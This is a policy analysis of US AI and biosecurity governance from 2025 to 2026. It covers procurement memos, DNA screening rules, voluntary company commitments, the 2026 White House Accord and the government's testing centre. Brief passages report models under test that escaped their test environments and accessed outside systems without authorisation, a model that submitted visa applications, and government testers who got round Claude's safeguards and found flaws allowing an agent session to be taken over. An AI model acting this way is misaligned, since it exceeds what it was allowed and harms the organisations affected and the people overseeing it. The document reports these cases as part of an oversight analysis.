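A separate memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, replaced Biden's M-24-18 on the same day in April 2025. It required agencies to revisit their procedures for acquiring AI within 270 days and to maximize their use of American products, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. Agencies must still judge early whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses.

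OMB again kept the statutory authority and changed the executive order it cited. In 2024 Young promised guidance on contracts under a section of the Advancing American AI Act and Biden's order. In 2025 Vought promised revised guidance under the same section of the Act and Trump's order.

The advice on what to ask of vendors has changed more. Young encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require test results, including red-teaming for discriminatory, misleading or unsafe outputs, and to write relevant NIST standards into contracts. Vought's corresponding advice in M-25-21 drops both red-teaming and NIST. It encourages agencies to test products in real-world conditions, keep monitoring performance after purchase, and check that vendors have not trained their models on the test data. Companies can still cite this advice when selling performance tests, but no longer when selling red-team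 tests built on the Generative AI Profile, although individual agencies can still ask for those.

In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, which tells agencies to write truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts for large language models. The memo implements an order Trump signed that July against what he called "woke AI" in government. Under Biden, OMB had wanted vendors to show that their models did not discriminate, whereas it now wants evidence that they do not favour an ideology. Both are conditions on a model's outputs that the government can set because it is a customer.

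### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Section 4.4 of the 2023 order applied the same method to biology. Researchers order DNA from companies by sending them the sequence they want, and some laboratories make it themselves with benchtop machines. Screening a request means comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. Screening tests DNA requests rather than AI models, but Biden included it in the executive order on AI because AI might help someone design a dangerous sequence, and that person would still need the physical DNA.

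*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces screening to voluntary government guidance from 2010, which companies turned into industry standards and updated in 2017. Biden's 2023 order added a financial condition. The White House science office (OSTP) released the resulting framework on 29 April 2024. Under its terms, anyone with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency.

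The government had no contract with most of these suppliers. It put the duty on the laboratories it funded and relied on them to buy elsewhere if a supplier did not comply. Suppliers declared their own compliance, usually in a statement on their websites. Their software had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) for sequences of concern. This window was to shrink to 50 in October 2026 to catch shorter dangerous fragments.

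Revoking the 2023 order in January 2025 did not clearly end these funding conditions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the funding agencies had already written the framework into their own requirements, and that at least the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department referred to it in public documents. According to the center's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, researchers expecting money from several agencies would probably have to check their suppliers from 26 April 2025, three months after the revocation.

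Nine days after that date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the order as countermanding the funding requirements. ASPR, more cautiously, left its description of the framework online under a notice that a new version was coming. A laboratory manager in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have concluded either that the requirements had been revoked or that they still applied.

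The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days after the order, it was still unclear whether one existed.

### What suppliers did in the meantime

Some suppliers kept their public commitments in place. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, a DNA maker, says in an attestation on its website that it belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose guidelines it describes as compliant with Executive Order 14110. Its sister company, Eurofins Genomics, told customers in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* to expect stricter screening from October 2026, the date set in the 2024 framework.

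An attestation is weak evidence of what a company does with its orders, and companies are often slow to update their websites. But these two companies had a reason to keep screening without the executive order, because the industry's own standards predate it. Coverage across the whole market is probably patchier. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*), which implies that the industry has not yet reached those levels.

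Others used the gap to ask for a stronger rule. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), which compiled advice from a biotechnology research consortium, recommended that grantees buy only from suppliers that had passed a third-party assessment. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, argued that self-attestation had left "dangerous gaps" and called for audits, stress tests and red-teaming. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening.

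### The replacement of November 2026

The White House finally issued a new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The authors of the analysis in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, who work on biosecurity at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, consider it stronger than the framework it replaced. It comes fully into force in October 2027 and works as follows:

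1. NIST writes standards for screening, maintains the list of dangerous sequences, and verifies the organisations or tools that screen orders.
2. A supplier sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener. It also checks its customers, reports flagged orders and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. The health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of suppliers that qualify.
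4. Laboratories with federal life sciences funding buy only from suppliers on the list.

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government, also applies. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) identifies the move from self-attestation to NIST verification as the main change.

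Trump's officials therefore kept Biden's method, tightened it and put NIST in charge of the testing. The 2024 framework was also due to reach the 50-nucleotide limit in October 2026, so a supplier that had prepared for that deadline had already done some of the work for the new one.

The policy has weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but noted that someone could order many shorter fragments from different suppliers and join them, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the benchtop machines already in use, which the policy does not cover, and to ways of modifying dangerous organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verification real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much in so little time. NIST's duties are "subject to the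 availability of funding".

Customers who take no federal money also have no screening requirement. Suppliers that serve both markets may find it easier to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to encourage screening abroad as well. That incentive will mostly affect foreign suppliers that want federally funded customers.

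The White House replaced the framework without a statutory requirement from Congress, and industry support probably helped. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole domestic market, and the policy's preamble says that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. A supplier that already pays for screening gains if its competitors have to pay too. Policy feedback theory predicts this kind of lobbying, although these companies wanted something broader than the old rule. Hopkins also lists bipartisan concern about national security and recent biosecurity incidents among the causes, and warns of regulatory capture.

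Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would write screening into law. NTI wants a combined version that covers all suppliers and has NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Until Congress passes a bill, a later administration can rewrite NSTM-6 as easily as the current administration replaced the framework.

### The software attestation

Biden had used purchasing in a similar way for software security. After his May 2021 cybersecurity order, OMB told agencies in September 2022 to buy software only from producers that attested to following secure development practices. The practices came from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which NIST later extended to AI models. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates the standard attestation form to March 2024.

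Vought ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 in a four-paragraph memorandum, M-26-05. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that he criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and argued that the policy had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it had neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs.

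Agencies may still use the form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers, since each agency can now ask for something different. The requirement's end was partly foreseeable. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the administration had already withdrawn a plan to put the attestation into federal procurement regulations, where it would have been harder to remove.

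It is less certain whether suppliers still follow the NIST framework. The best testimony comes from Lipner, the head of SAFECode, a trade body for software makers, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. He did not find the attestation especially burdensome and complained mainly that it covered only part of the framework. He thinks any organisation with a mature security programme will almost certainly meet the framework's requirements anyway and produce the records to show it.

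That is an informed opinion rather than a survey, and SAFECode represents companies that take security seriously. If he is right, the attestation made little difference to the best suppliers. It mattered most for suppliers that would not otherwise have followed the practices, and they now have the least reason to continue, unless a particular agency still asks for the attestation.

Vought's objection to the software form closely resembles the campaigners' objection to DNA attestations, which was that a supplier could sign a statement without becoming much safer. The government responded by having NIST verify the DNA screeners, but it dropped the common requirement for software. Suppliers' preferences may help explain the difference. DNA suppliers wanted their competitors to face the same rule, whereas Lipner's account suggests that leading software makers could accept the attestation or do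 without it. Security risk alone does not explain the difference, since insecure software is a security risk too.

### How well purchasing power holds a test in place

| Condition | Statute that called for it | Time without a clear government-wide rule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of agencies' own AI | AI in Government Act of 2020, for the memorandum but not clearly for the tests | None, though the new deadline came a year later | The agency |
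| DNA screening | None | 18 months, from May 2025 to November 2026 | Suppliers at first, NIST under the new policy |
| Software attestation | None apparent | Since January 2026 | Each agency decides |

With only three cases, any pattern is tentative. A statute seems to have prevented a gap in the AI rules. The DNA policy shows that a condition can also return without a statute, but its return took much longer, and people with something to gain had to keep asking for it.

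Funding conditions can also outlast the order behind them because other documents contain them. The DNA framework formally survived the 2023 order's revocation in January 2025 because agencies had copied it into their own funding requirements. The reporting duty in section 4.2 of the order had not been copied in this way. However, contracts and grants expire, and officials can write different terms into the next ones.

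Conditions attached to federal money also apply only where the government spends it. M-25-21 protects a person whose benefits claim a federal agency assesses with AI, but not one whose private insurer uses the same model. NSTM-6 covers a university laboratory with a federal grant but not a privately funded one. Within those limits, the government can ask for things that no general law requires, and it does not need a vote in Congress to do so.

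The drawback for companies that sell tests is that the customer can change what it wants tested. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, OMB's advice on generative AI went from red-teaming for discriminatory outputs to contract terms on ideological neutrality. A vendor that kept the same federal customers throughout could still have had to rewrite its test suite.

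## Company commitments made to the White House

In July 2023, three months before he signed the executive order, Biden asked the largest AI developers for voluntary commitments. They made eight, covering testing, security and public information. Trump could not revoke these commitments, because the companies had made them and they were not part of any executive order. But Biden had set up no way to check whether the companies kept them, so after he left office, compliance was largely up to the companies.

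### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the text, the companies promised to:

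1. red-team their models, with both internal and external testers, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, autonomous control of systems, societal harms and other national security risks
2. share information with governments and other companies about safety concerns, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders
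4. offer bounties to outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety
7. research societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy
8. work on major problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI

The companies' red-teaming promise already covered much of what Biden put in the October 2023 order, including weapons and cyberattacks, but it did not specify how much testing was enough.

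The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company whose best model trailed GPT-4 would have promised very little. In September, when a second group of companies signed, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best, so the commitments could apply to a company's new models even if they were weaker than GPT-4.

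The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The order's reporting duty overlapped with the promise to share information. A signatory could therefore have argued that this promise lapsed when the duty took effect, and that revoking the order did not restore it. No signatory seems to have made this argument.

### How well they kept the promises

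Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned the point on trust and safety teams if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

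Two researchers independently scored the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%), and the team settled the rest by discussion. If both researchers awarded points about half the time, they would have agreed on half the decisions by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be about 0.5, compared with 0.86 for the graders of AIR-Bench. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which also left companies very free to interpret what they had promised.

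The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Scores on individual commitments varied even more.

| Promise, or part of one | Result at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming that covers every listed risk | 2 of 16 companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
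| Sharing information with government | 2 of 16 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Joining a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Protecting model weights | Average score of 17% |
| Bounties for outside reports | Average score of 34% |
| Identifying AI-generated content | Average score of 92%, or 84% among the eight companies with audio or image models |

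The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero on the three indicators and none of the other five met all three, so the average could not exceed 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the sixth promise committed companies to publishing anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Companies with no audio or image models got full marks for identifying content made by such models, and Meta earned the point on protecting children for a partnership with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected.

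It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But its members are also the companies most likely to have run such tests anyway.

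The study's evidence ends 20 days before Trump revoked the order, so it is a useful baseline but cannot show whether companies became less careful afterwards. Nobody seems to have repeated the scoring since.

Companies earned some of their points through the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing centre. All 16 met the indicator on joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with government through agreements with it. The promises never depended on the order, but companies were keeping some of them through an institute that the next president could redirect.

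### The commitments that disappeared from Anthropic's website

Anthropic tracked its voluntary commitments on a web page that it later renamed the Transparency Hub. In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the 2023 White House commitments were missing from the page and reported this on X. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing text included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. A separate Biden-era pledge on AI-generated sexual abuse images was still there.

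Readers had reason to suspect a political motive, because Trump had revoked the order weeks earlier and told agencies to promote AI free from "ideological bias". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote.

Anthropic restored the text. In the version of the page last updated on 28 August 2025, the 2023 commitments are fourth in a list of eight. They are also fourth in an archived copy that Anthropic dated 19 November 2024, but that copy may not show what the page contained before the text was removed. It describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the copy in that month or later, possibly after restoring the commitments.

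The practices themselves seem to have continued. The archived copy, the August 2025 version and the current page, which Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026, all describe research on discriminatory outputs and information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum. These are the company's own descriptions, but they support Clark's account, because a company trying to please the new administration would probably have removed the discrimination research from the page as well.

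The page also has labels headed "Related Commitments" beside the practices. Anthropic's external testing, for instance, has labels for the G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, two pledges made at a summit in Seoul and, in the latest version, an industry group called the Trusted Tech Alliance. None of the three versions has a label for the 2023 White House commitments, which appear only in the closing list of the first two. Deleting them from that list therefore left every practice still linked to other commitments, which may also be how someone could delete them without noticing.

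There is less evidence about the other signatories. People of Color in Tech reported that several technology companies confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed, although several had removed diversity language from their websites. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* cites developers' adoption of "White House voluntary commitments" as one building block for national rules. OpenAI probably meant the 2023 commitments, since it still used the testing centre's name from before the September 2026 Accord. It now uses them as evidence that a federal system could build on what companies already do.

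### G7 and Seoul as substitutes

The 2023 G7 code of conduct has 11 commitments on matters such as risk management and transparency. Companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House text, but they can say that they follow it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their main element is that each developer has a safety framework, which sets out how it will test for severe risks and respond to them.

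Both texts overlap with the 2023 commitments, and a US president cannot revoke either one unilaterally. An American developer that expected a change of administration therefore had good reason to tie its evaluation framework to them as well.

The G7 and Seoul texts give less protection against a change of mind at the company, because both are voluntary. If Anthropic's managers decided that external testing cost too much, they could drop it no matter how many pledges its label referred to. Under the test for independent anchors, the two texts count as independent when a government changes its policy but as one when the company does.

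### From promises to the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two months after it signed the White House commitments. The commitments had called for red-teaming but attached no consequence to a bad result. The policy added a consequence by requiring the company to have stronger safeguards in place when a model reaches a certain level of capability. On an archived web page, Anthropic explained that a model past such a threshold would pose "intolerable levels of risk" under its existing safeguards. The thresholds then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research.

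A test written into a policy like this is more useful than one in a general promise, because staff know what to do with the result. But the company can rewrite the policy at any time.

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a public statement criticising the company cited this decision that November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. On its transparency page, Anthropic gives only a general reason, that the update reflects "our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". The usual argument against pausing alone is that a developer that stops may let rivals with weaker safeguards take the lead. This argument has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic first published the policy.

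Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it decides whether the risks of its models allow it to continue developing and deploying them. The reports go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect board members, and independent outsiders may review them. The policy still has thresholds that require safeguards. The tests therefore continue, and the public may learn more from them than before. But a bad result is now one factor in Anthropic's decision, when it might once have triggered a pause the company had promised in advance.

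Companies sometimes have good reason to change these policies. A threshold from 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026, and a test that every model now passes or fails helps nobody. The problem is that the same people write the rule, run the test and decide whether the rule was too strict. When Trump revoked the order, the government published the revocation, but a company can change a web page without telling anyone. One such change in early 2025 came to light only because a watchdog noticed it. Anthropic keeps archived copies of its page for each half-year since January 2025, which makes later changes easier to find.

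In December 2025 Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it may go further than the law or differ from it. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation, so most of the dangers in the 2023 red-teaming promise are now in a document subject to regulatory oversight. Discrimination is not among the risks Anthropic lists for the framework, and the company's work on it still depends on voluntary pledges and its own choice.

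### The Accord of September 2026

Trump secured a set of promises of his own on 29 September 2026, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Reports from December name SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. The Accord has four layers:

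1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
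4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Large companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. The clause on hacking stems from more recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

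The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no stated penalty. Trump called it morally binding and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

It does have some follow-up, which the 2023 commitments lacked. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force had by then taken its first action, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure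 to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Companies had promised in 2023 to share such information with governments, but Wang and colleagues found public evidence of only two doing so.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

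| What each company has to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Convene the independent board committee (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

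These dates are easier to check than anything in the 2023 text, at least for the steps that companies announce. They are also easy to meet on paper. A company can keep its promise on audits by signing a contract before the new year, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which will be the companies' own internal rules. An auditor could then confirm that a company follows its rules without assessing whether those rules are adequate.

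### Who may audit

The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows two different kinds of organisation. An audit or certification firm usually checks whether a company follows its written procedures, while an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that has tested Anthropic's models, tries to find out what a model can do. Judging whether controls work takes both skills. An audit firm might confirm that a monitoring system ran every day without being able to tell whether the system would catch a model breaking out of its test environment.

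US law determines who may audit the accounts of a listed company. The Accord's reported terms include no comparable rule. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for *Fortune*, Desai (2026) criticised this "giant loophole" in the deal and asked, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, as the article discloses. Requiring accreditation would be reasonable, since somebody independent would then have checked the auditor. It would also favour firms that already have accreditation, including Schellman, over research groups that know more about the models.

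The large accounting firms are also interested. EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), published five weeks after the signing, advises directors on more active oversight of AI. EY could sell services to the boards it is advising. Whoever defines a proper audit now may collect fees from it for a long time, as the Victorian railway accountants did.

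The companies will hire the auditors themselves, which creates the usual risk of capture. They have only four weeks from the December meeting to hire them, and Kalkar and colleagues had warned that qualified evaluators are scarce. Companies that already work with outside testers will probably extend those contracts. That would be quick and might well produce competent audits, but would do little to establish the auditors' independence.

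### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 in the end | 6 |
| Models | New generative models above a stated level of power | Frontier models, during training and deployment |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Internal controls, with internal and external checks on them |
| Risks named | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous control of systems, societal harms, national security | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, unintended hacking or access |
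| Information sharing | With governments and other companies, about risks and capabilities | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Model weights | Protect them from theft | No separate layer |
| Outside reports of flaws | Bounties | No separate layer |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or other identification | None |
| Public reporting | On capabilities, limitations and safety | None among the layers, which report to the board |
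| Bias, privacy and social benefit | Two of the eight promises | None |
| Board oversight | None | An independent committee |
| Duration | Until regulations cover the same issues | No stated end, with possible codification later |
| Deadlines | None | Two, added in December |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Accord gives more detail than the 2023 text on how a company should organise its checks and less on what it should check for. It still covers the most dangerous capabilities but leaves out bias, which is consistent with the stated reasons for revoking the order. It also includes monitoring during training, while the 2023 text was mostly about making products safe before release. This is an improvement, since several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were still testing their models.

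All of the Accord's six signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Those five averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' scoring, compared with 53% overall, so the Accord mostly covers companies that already disclosed a good deal. Eleven of the 2023 signatories have not signed the Accord, including Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop advanced models.

If a company signed both the Accord and the earlier commitments to Biden, the earlier ones should still apply. They were to last until regulations covered the same issues, and the Accord is not a regulation. OpenAI and Google are therefore still committed to the public reports and bias research they promised Biden, even if the Accord omits them. They could argue that newer state or European laws have replaced some of these promises, but only where those laws cover the same issues.

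Wang and colleagues recommended that the next set of commitments be precise, target particular kinds of company, and be verifiable by the public. The Accord does better than the 2023 text on the first two, though Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, has the same obligations as the model developers. It does little to make the commitments publicly verifiable. Wang and colleagues suggested that each company publish a progress report six months after signing, which for the Accord would be the end of March 2027. None of the agreed deadlines is for such a report, and the auditors' findings go to the board.

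## The government's testing centre and its agreements with developers

Several companies earned marks for keeping their 2023 commitments by working with a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. In late 2026 the centre still exists, under its third name. It has the same budget as in 2024 and still tests models for dangerous capabilities, but its mission is narrower and it has no permanent head. The compulsory reports that Biden ordered in 2023 have ended, and Commerce never finished the rule that would have made them routine.

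### Three names for one centre

Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within two days of Biden's order and placed it inside NIST. *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, which Robusto wrote for the campaign group ARI in early 2025, explains that Commerce set up the institute under powers it already had. Many people assumed from the timing that the order had created it. The institute helped carry out the order, but revoking the order did not abolish it, and its staff could keep working until told to stop.

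Robusto expected the institute to survive, with at least a new name and more emphasis on innovation and American leadership. This is roughly what happened. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

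| | AISI | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Mission | The science of AI safety, including risks to the public and to individual rights | Contact point for industry, tests for security risks, assessment of foreign models | Same as CAISI's, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Leadership | A director, who left in February 2025 | Two directors in quick succession in 2026 | The head of NIST, as acting director |
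| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Legal basis | Commerce's general powers | The same | The same |

The centre's mission changed when it was first renamed, but the second renaming mostly changed the wording. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page about a partner organisation, reproduces the opening sentence of CAISI's mission. The sentence on the centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, differs only in the centre's name and in using "SI" instead of "AI".

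Under that mission, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had covered all three dangers, so the centre's testers could keep much of their earlier work, but the list does not include discrimination. The centre also has tasks that are more about competition than safety. It assesses how capable foreign models are and whether they contain backdoors, and it represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

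The centre's funding has not kept pace with this list. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts the centre's 2026 budget at $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Smith (2026) reported for the trade site ExecutiveGov that in March 2026 the centre was looking for AI experts to help with its growing work under the AI Action Plan. It has since lost staff, though public sources give no reliable headcount.

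The centre has still done a good deal of testing. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and after June it assessed another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST's announcements also list a joint project with the British institute and guidance on the statistics of evaluating language models. The centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate models before federal agencies buy them. That agreement gives it work from within the government that does not depend on developers' goodwill.

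### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

In January 2024, at the 90-day deadline in Biden's executive order, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers. A lasting reporting system needed a regulation, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024.

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out or planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then send questions about the company's training, security and red-team results. The bureau invited public comments but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

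On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the order that called for the rule and separately froze unfinished regulations from the previous administration until his own officials had reviewed them. These actions stopped work on the rule, which does not appear to have become final since. Robusto thought this outcome likely at the time, because some Republicans in Congress had called the reporting duty a flawed use of the Defense Production Act. The Act allows the government to collect information from industry, but a permanent duty to report safety tests would have gone further than most earlier uses of that power.

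Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report when foreign customers used their computers to train large models. Commerce proposed a rule requiring this in January 2024 but never completed it. The rule's legal basis was partly the national emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump kept in force, so the new administration could have finished it.

The revocation ended less than the text of section 4.2 suggests, because no permanent reporting system existed yet. It is unclear how much information Commerce collected in 2024. A company that had set up a reporting team for the proposed rule, which never took effect, would have had less to undo if it had waited for the final version.

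### What voluntary agreements gave the government

In August 2024 AISI, the government's testing centre, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. AISI would also work with each company on measuring and reducing risks. Neither agreement relied on the reporting duty, so both could continue after it lapsed.

AISI and its British counterpart used this access that autumn to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They published findings on whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get round Claude's built-in safeguards and mostly succeeded.

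The centre continued testing for both companies under the new name Lutnick had given it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined these flaws with another technique to take control of the session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

This example shows an advantage of the agreements over the reporting duty in section 4.2. Under that duty, a company would have told the government what its own testers had found. Here, outsiders with access to the product found something the company had missed, and the company could act on it at once. The agreements therefore put a separate body between the regulator and the company.

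The agreements replaced only part of the reporting duty in section 4.2. That duty applied to any developer above the compute threshold, willing or not, whereas an agreement covers only companies that sign. A centre that tests a nearly finished model also learns little about the training plans, security measures and computing clusters that section 4.2 covered. And a company that dislikes the results can stop taking part, which gives the centre a reason to stay on good terms with it.

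### The executive order of June 2026

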